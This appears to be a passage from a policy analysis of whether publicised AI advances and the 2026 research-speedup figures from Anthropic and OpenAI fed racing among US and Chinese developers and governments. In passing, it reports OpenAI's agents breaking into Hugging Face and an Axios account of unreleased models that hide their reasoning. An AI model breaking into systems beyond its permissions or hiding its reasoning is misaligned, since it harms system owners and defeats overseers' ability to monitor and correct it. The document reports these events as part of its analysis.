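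### Whether any developer changed its pace

In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May he told the Senate the company had no plans to start in the next six months. This was roughly what the pause letter had asked for, but Altman had criticised the letter and didn't present the delay as a response to it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check these statements. In November he told the *Financial Times* the company was working on GPT-5.

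On 10 May, seven weeks after the letter called for a pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini. In December it claimed that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before the letter, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023 because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

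Italy provided the clearest case of outside pressure working. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority could enforce an existing law with fines. It wasn't trying to slow AI development, and the order didn't do so.

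### What remained by 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring developers to report every quarter, but never finished it. Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train models without proper safeguards lasted until February 2026.

Other measures lasted longer. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and it still does so under a slightly different name. The European Union was already drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models during 2023. Those duties, which took effect in August 2025, include assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models, but they don't limit the speed of development.

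### Why the calls for caution had so little effect

Voters may not have cared enough to make politicians act. AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of Americans called AI the most important political issue. In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, but 66% said the same of nuclear weapons. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

Shallow public concern might explain why Congress did so little, but it doesn't explain why the companies led by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept building after all three had signed the extinction-risk statement. Pew also measured the same level of concern in 2023 as in 2026, when all three supported a slower pace.

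Governments also lacked the means to act. No American law let an official stop a training run because the model might be dangerous, and a new president could cancel Biden's order without Congress. Congress could have passed such a law but didn't, partly for lack of political pressure.

The difficulty of checking compliance would have mattered if the companies had agreed to pause. The letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, and Altman's statement about GPT-5 showed how hard that would be. But none of the leading companies offered to stop if the others did, and Google openly announced that it was training Gemini. Better monitoring would have made little difference to companies that didn't want to slow down, so 2023 is a poor test of whether mutual visibility helps companies that do.

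A later essay by one of them helps explain why they didn't want to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers couldn't have used the time well. The models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying the dangers of later AI in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Business Standard also reported that earlier debates about catastrophic risk were often about hypothetical future systems.

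This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms that think the danger is low prefer to race even if they can see everything their rivals do. The view is also convenient for Amodei, who runs a company that grew enormously in the meantime. He considers mainly what researchers could have learned from the models, but the letter also proposed using the time to write shared safety rules, train auditors and set up regulators, none of which required a model capable of deception.

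Amodei now considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also regrets that laws take time while AI advances quickly. Developers and governments could have started on embedded evaluators and legislation in 2023. He still opposes a pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he proposed legal limits on the speed of development instead.

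## How the Chinese state and industry responded to visible American advances

President Trump opposes a slowdown because of China, and Amodei gave a similar reason at Davos for not slowing down alone. Both assume that China would keep developing AI whatever American companies did. There is little evidence on whether China speeds up when it sees what American companies have achieved, because the Chinese state rarely publishes drafts or minutes. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it is hard to tell whether China is reacting to American progress or to the sanctions.

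### AlphaGo and the national plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who then led the world rankings. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

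Many people connect these events. In a book excerpt published by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik moment". *The New York Times* attributed a similar phrase to two professors who had advised the Chinese government, and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated it. The professors' account is more credible than Lee's, because Lee runs a fund in Beijing that gains when people believe in Chinese AI.

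The dates show that officials were already interested in AI:

- In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project.
- In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of 11 priorities for combining the internet with the rest of the economy.
- On 5 March 2016, four days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, the national legislature began considering a five-year plan that included AI.
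- In May 2016 the government issued a three-year plan for an AI market of roughly 100 billion yuan by 2018.
- In March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, said that officials were drafting a national AI plan.

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have prompted the plan, since officials finished the text only six weeks later, on 8 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The games against Lee Sedol could have mattered more. According to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Jeffrey Ding, who was then studying Chinese AI policy at Oxford, called them "a watershed moment" because people all over China saw them.

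Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) placed the plan in a line of earlier Chinese science and technology programmes. DigiChina's translators disagreed about whether the plan was a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", or a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it (*AI Policy and China*). If it was a manoeuvre, AlphaGo may have been useful to officials who already wanted a bigger AI budget.

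The near-term targets don't suggest panic. The 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, modestly more than the earlier plan's target of 100 billion by 2018, although the two plans define the industry differently. The 2030 deadline and the ambition to lead the world were new. The White House had also published a strategy for AI research in October 2016. Officials may take a rival government's plan more seriously than a program's success at a board game.

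AlphaGo probably raised the priority of something Beijing would have done anyway. AlphaGo is still the least confounded of the Chinese cases, because the United States had not yet imposed broad chip controls.

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies could see what it did and how popular it was. Baidu unveiled a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and Alibaba followed in April. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced he would put $50 million of his own money into building a Chinese OpenAI. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, counted 238 large models in China by October and called the duplication a waste.

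Chinese researchers had been building such models for years. Baidu introduced its first Ernie model in 2019, and in 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, as OpenAI's GPT-3. ChatGPT added evidence of a market for them. Wang's announcement is unusually good evidence of this because he named the foreign company he wanted to match, while most founders leave others to guess their reasons.

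In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for an environment that encourages innovation, and for guarding against risks. The Chinese phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or merely general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the statement can be read as a superpower entering the race to AGI or as industrial policy for a new kind of software.

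*AI Policy in China* identifies six provincial-level governments with their own policies on AGI or large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies mainly promote development, though they also mention ethics and safety testing. China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally, so the local ones may hint at what the central government wants.

The same spring, on 11 April, the internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI. The draft would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, which took effect in August, required them only to take effective steps to improve its quality, and it exempted models that companies don't offer to the public. Providers still had to keep their chatbots' answers within political limits. So the regulator became more lenient during the rush, and it never restricted how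 capable a model could be. China was already regulating AI-generated content before ChatGPT. It had adopted rules on synthetic images, audio and text on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

Publicity about AI's dangers also reached China that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese concern about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It says prominent Chinese figures then took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the statement on extinction risk, which helped make safety an official priority, though one that ranks below growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had earlier found a significant shift in how Chinese scientists and officials viewed the subject. As in the United States, visible progress thus led to competition sooner than to concern.

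### Why DeepSeek pursued general AI

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that the fund had accumulated chips gradually, largely out of curiosity about what AI could do. The fund had about 10,000 by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a second interview in 2024, he said Chinese companies had grown used to applying other people's inventions and couldn't remain followers forever. He also said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

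The early chip purchases support Liang's account, though founders have reasons to tell flattering stories about themselves. He seems to have wanted to join the Americans at the frontier, and he describes this goal as more about originality than national security.

DeepSeek's R1, one of its best-known products, followed a visible American advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed that the approach worked but hid the model's raw reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025 and published its method. Its paper credited OpenAI with introducing the approach. OpenAI had therefore created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and a capable team needed about four months to work out the details.

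High-level state support came after DeepSeek's success. On the day R1 appeared, Premier Li Qiang hosted Liang at a meeting of experts, and in February Xi Jinping invited him to a gathering of business leaders. In March the government announced a state-guided venture fund expected to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies. In April Xi told the Politburo that China had to become self-reliant in AI, including in chips and basic software, and warned that the technology brought unprecedented risks.

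A Chinese advance brought Liang to the leaders' attention. They may have been more willing to spend because DeepSeek had shown that the Americans were within reach, just as players in the patent races tried hardest when they were tied. But officials had probably planned the fund before R1, since one of that size takes longer than two months to design.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws that people had missed for years. It gave access only to selected organisations, most of them large American companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Chinese companies could read about what the model did but couldn't use it.

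ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several Chinese reactions. Few commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, arguing that disclosing a threat prompts people to defend themselves, while releasing the capability could cause a catastrophe. An anonymous security researcher also thought it made sense to let large companies fix their systems first.

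Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC were more worried about the country being shut out. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos found flaws, but they wouldn't get the early warnings or the fixes. The analysts expected the gap between Chinese and foreign security companies to widen. An article for founders argued that if American companies stop selling their best models, Chinese developers won't be able to distil them (train their own models on the answers) and will find it harder to learn how they work.

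Showing the capability while restricting access therefore gave Chinese readers reason both to be cautious and to build their own. Publishing a research speedup may do the same.

According to an interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the Chinese government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda before Mythos but had not settled on a position. In May, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described an article in which Chinese experts cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective international response. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many people in Chinese AI were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some asked why the Americans, who lack a basic federal framework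 for AI, kept presenting themselves as the leaders on safety.

In August The Next Web reported that Beijing was drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions on American AI companies. By then the two governments were also arguing over Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that companies in both countries do this, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

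Some Chinese developers became more careful. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks in October. These steps resemble Anthropic's, but no public evidence shows that Chinese companies took them because of Mythos. Their own models had become more dangerous, which could be enough to explain the change. The government also issued a third version of its AI safety framework in September, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the updates as annual, so the timing is weak evidence of a response to Mythos.

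### Anthropic's June essay and Chinese work on AI that improves AI

Chinese officials seem not to have replied publicly to Anthropic's June essay on AI building AI. But in July, speakers at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai discussed recursive self-improvement. They included the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who heads a state-backed AI laboratory. Xi attended the main conference for the first time that month.

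The official silence doesn't prove indifference, since an intelligence agency alarmed by the essay would have no reason to say so. Chinese readers also have easy access to such warnings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential WeChat account summarised an earlier Amodei essay within a day, faithfully and with evident sympathy for him, even though he had called for chip controls against China.

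Chinese researchers were working on automating AI research independently of the June essay. In July 2025 a team centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which describes an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on the design of neural networks. The team reported 1,773 experiments and 106 designs that it judged better than earlier ones. The designs were tested only on small models, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

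Other Chinese work aims to get more out of scarce chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's test of how well AI can write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. The test uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese developers need because they can't freely buy Nvidia's. Clark thinks the test will help China develop its own form of recursive self-improvement. SendTech Times' *China's AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test* is more cautious. It finds the strongest evidence in narrow engineering tasks and little evidence that AI does whole research projects.

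No large Chinese developer appears to publish a regular measure of its research speedup, as Anthropic now does. American companies therefore know less about the pace of Chinese research than Chinese companies know about the pace of American research, although Chinese developers often release their models for anyone to examine. If calming a race requires rivals to publish too, Chinese developers do not yet meet that condition.

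### The answer to the calls for pacing

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. He also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the world. The Chinese government responded to the chip request and the warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

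Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Beijing might ask what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm stops only if it trusts its rival to stop too. A proposal that has the stronger side slow down but keep its lead, while the weaker side has to accept fewer chips, gives the weaker side little reason to trust its rival.

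Jeffrey Ding makes a related complaint in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accusing the company of treating contested beliefs as settled in an earlier paper. That paper contrasted a commanding American lead by 2028 with a close race that ends in authoritarian leadership. Chinese officials who read it could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's talk of safety serves American primacy.

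McGuire defends the controls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless pressure changes its calculations, so he would combine a narrow dialogue with tight export controls. On that view, one should expect a hostile answer to Amodei from a government that isn't under enough pressure yet. The trouble is that almost any Chinese response short of agreement would seem to confirm this argument.

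### Telling American progress from American export controls

The first broad US chip export controls came on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT. Nearly everything Chinese companies have done since could be a response to either, so the dates don't help much in telling the two effects apart. The content of a response is a better guide. A visible product shows competitors what customers want and what is technically possible, which should lead to more models. Controls make foreign chips scarce and their supply unreliable, which should lead to more domestic chips and to software that needs fewer chips.

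The 2023 rush in China produced chatbots, and most of the companies involved wanted Nvidia chips if they could get them. In May 2024 the state set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan, its largest so far. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry building around its shortage of computing power. A speaker in AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* argues that export controls have sped up Chinese independence and wrecked necessary cooperation.

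But China's desire for independence also predates the controls. It set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, when AI was beginning to attract attention and eight years before the controls. The controls motivate Chinese developers but also slow them, as Liang's complaint shows. Crediting all Chinese chip spending to the controls, or all Chinese model-building to American publicity, overstates their effects.

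Publicity can also affect China through export controls. If an American company announces a large research speedup and Washington tightens limits on chip sales to protect the lead, Beijing will react to the new rules even if it ignored the announcement.

### Whether Beijing wants to spread AI or to race to superintelligence

Many specialists think that Beijing cares more about diffusion, the spread of useful AI through the economy, than about reaching superintelligence first. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 supports this view. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. The 2017 plan also measured success largely by the size of the industry.

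Chinese leaders have also spoken against a race. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Ding Xuexiang, one of seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, includes the Foreign Ministry's 2023 proposal for an international body within the United Nations to govern AI. Such statements are easy to make, and they suit a country that is behind and would like the leading country to slow down.

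If Beijing has little interest in superintelligence and officials don't expect AGI soon, they have no reason to race towards it, but they also have little reason to make concessions to avoid it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they would consider the hazard too low to want pacing.

The opposite case starts with the companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the goal. Months earlier, the company had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, notes that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising long-term development and safety testing. Investors are interested too. X-Risk Daily reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek's valuation had tripled to $51.5 billion in under three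 weeks.

China may also be focusing on diffusion out of necessity. A country short of advanced chips can put the ones it has into useful services more easily than into a giant training run, and it could change course if it had enough. A state that wanted to race in secret would also publish much the same documents. A clear sign of a race would be Beijing taking chips from cloud services and giving them to one developer for a single very large model.

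Publicity about research speedups would affect a government focused on diffusion differently from one already racing. The first would read that AI makes engineers several times as productive and want its own engineers to have such tools, which would speed up Chinese AI research even if no one had decided to race. The second would look for signs that the leader was getting too far ahead to catch. The evidence so far fits the first description better for the state and the second for a few companies. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the companies train the models.

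### The dialogue of 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. It achieved little, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side. During the 2026 visit, the two sides agreed to talk again but issued no joint statement on AI and started no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", as quoted by ORF Middle East.

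Xi visited Washington in late September, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account of that meeting and the one from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

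| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI takes no major military action by itself | The countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

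Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the two countries are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own. The difference over human control is more substantial, because Bessent described a specific limit on weapons, while Xinhua reported a general principle that any government could endorse.

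On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but notes that he gave no details. Neither KJZZ nor Rediff mentions a working session of the dialogue.

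The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would carry news of accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to share. A government could use the channel to correct a false alarm about a cyberattack, but not to find out whether the other country's laboratories had sped up or slowed down.

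Meanwhile the chip dispute continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the détente. On 20 November Trump said that only older chips should go to China, and added that if the United States didn't sell chips to the Chinese, they would make their own.

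## What followed the speedup figures that AI companies published in 2026

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published three sets of measures of how fast AI research was going. What rivals, investors and officials did next is the most direct evidence available on whether publicizing speedups fuels or dampens a race. AlphaGo and ChatGPT had shown people what AI could do, but neither came with such measures.

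The period after the companies published their figures is hard to interpret because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the middle of it, from 11 to 13 July. The break-in would probably have prompted calls for caution even if neither company had published a figure.

### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic's June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, in addition to the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

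Other figures came from tests. Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 the average result was about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. Anthropic warned against treating this as the speedup of real training. It also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, but another Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

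On 6 September, OpenAI claimed that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person in its research organisation. It was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though it had many more chips than at the start. Someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

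These numbers measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, but not how much faster its research goes. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had itself set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

Eleven days later, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index. The company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings.

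All three disclosures were self-reported, and the two companies measured different things, so a rival who read them all could not have worked out which company was ahead.

### What an outside measurement added

METR published the first independent estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

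The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica notes, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

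Staff who used the strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Redwood Research formula, which estimates how much faster labour speeds up progress, can help compare this with the measured 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formula, staff would have to work nearly four times as fast to produce that speedup, far less than the reported 12 times. This check is rough because the formula's exponents are uncertain and not everyone uses the strongest model.

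The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's figure led many people who follow the subject closely to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Yet six weeks before METR's figure came out, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for a new model. Forecasters seem to have given an outsider's estimate more weight than a similar one from the company.

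They also had little other evidence. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

METR, an outside evaluator, also cast doubt on Anthropic's self-assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

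Anthropic had the right to redact the main assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that describing what drives the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

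Anthropic therefore believes that some publicity would fuel racing, and it distinguishes publishing the size of a speedup from revealing its causes. This follows the distinction between a figure and a method, but a company with trade secrets would also want to keep the causes private.

### Whether rivals published more or sped up

OpenAI published its data three months after Anthropic's essay, but it might have announced its research intern anyway, because it had set a September 2026 deadline for it the previous autumn. Anthropic's example is more likely to have affected how much detail OpenAI gave.

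In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, went further by disclosing how well the company's models predict the next piece of text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki conceded that the numbers gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought common safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity.

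Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable scores from other laboratories. Although two companies were publishing more about themselves, the industry was some way from mutual visibility.

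Google said less about its speedup. In September its executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its competitors were talking about slowing down.

That looks like racing, but it is weak evidence that the figures caused the racing. Companies take months to plan, train and test a frontier model, so Google must have begun much of this work before September. Other signs of effort have the same timing problem. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions that xAI had raised $20 billion, but xAI announced that round in January.

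OpenAI's pretraining scores improved sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation. Such investments would have begun well before Anthropic's June essay. If he is right, Anthropic's publications contributed little to the clearest acceleration at a rival.

Amodei conceded in his November essay that for Anthropic, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that the company's pursuit of superintelligence makes others pursue it too. But Anthropic leads in products that anyone can buy, so its rivals would have felt pressure to keep up even if it had kept every internal figure secret.

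### What investors did

Anthropic was preparing to go public while it released its figures. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, two weeks after METR's assessment. The Straits Times called the debut record-breaking in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay as marketing for the listing, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. McCandlish says that Anthropic arranged the METR assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic could have had both motives.

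The evidence from the share price is inconclusive. There was no share price when METR published its figure of 1.9, so nobody can measure how investors reacted to it. On 24 November the shares fell below their offer price of $83 for the first time. Axios published a report the same day about staff who feared their companies' unreleased models, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that the shares fell before regular trading opened, and other news may explain the fall.

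On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, and the company's shares rose 7–8%. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, index funds had to buy Anthropic shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does suggest they didn't expect it to seriously hurt the company, even though the prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue.

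### How Washington responded

David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture came before the June essay, so it can't have been a reaction to the essay. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports.

On 29 September the administration and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that left the companies in charge of their own pace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, the executives promised to "self-police" AI development. Amodei thought the accord supported steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators.

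These events don't resemble the feared response, in which officials see a speedup figure and start a crash programme. They also give little support to the view that informed officials choose caution. Trump wanted to win the AI race long before anyone published a figure, and he still wanted to afterwards.

Members of Congress who asked for stronger action were mostly reacting to the Axios report about models that hide their reasoning and staff who don't trust their executives, rather than to the speedup figures. Those subjects are easier for a politician to explain than a change in the slope of a benchmark index. After the report, Representative Greg Casar wanted Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year.

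### The calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Amodei and Kaplan signed, appeared in July. It has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

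The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race", which goes further than asking for the means to slow down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed that American support was vital to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

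Schulman also said he signed because he thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, a reason that matches the theory of joint slowdowns. Many employees may already have worried in private, but the public list of names let each of them see that the others worried too, and that competitors' leaders could see this as well. The statement didn't make the companies' actual speed common knowledge.

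Anthropic's essay may not have prompted the statement, even though it came out about a month earlier and Clark worked on the essay and signed the statement. The signatories work inside these companies and can watch AI speed up research for themselves. What people there had already seen may have led to both the essay and the statement.

Amodei's essay of 12 September is the clearest case of someone citing a disclosure to argue for restraint. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He cited Anthropic's June essay for this, along with the one Pachocki had published six days earlier alongside OpenAI's figures. The second reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

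Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. According to The Indian Express, he said this had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", so OpenAI was discussing it without Amodei's prompting. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, while Mark Zuckerberg preferred to rely on independent evaluators.

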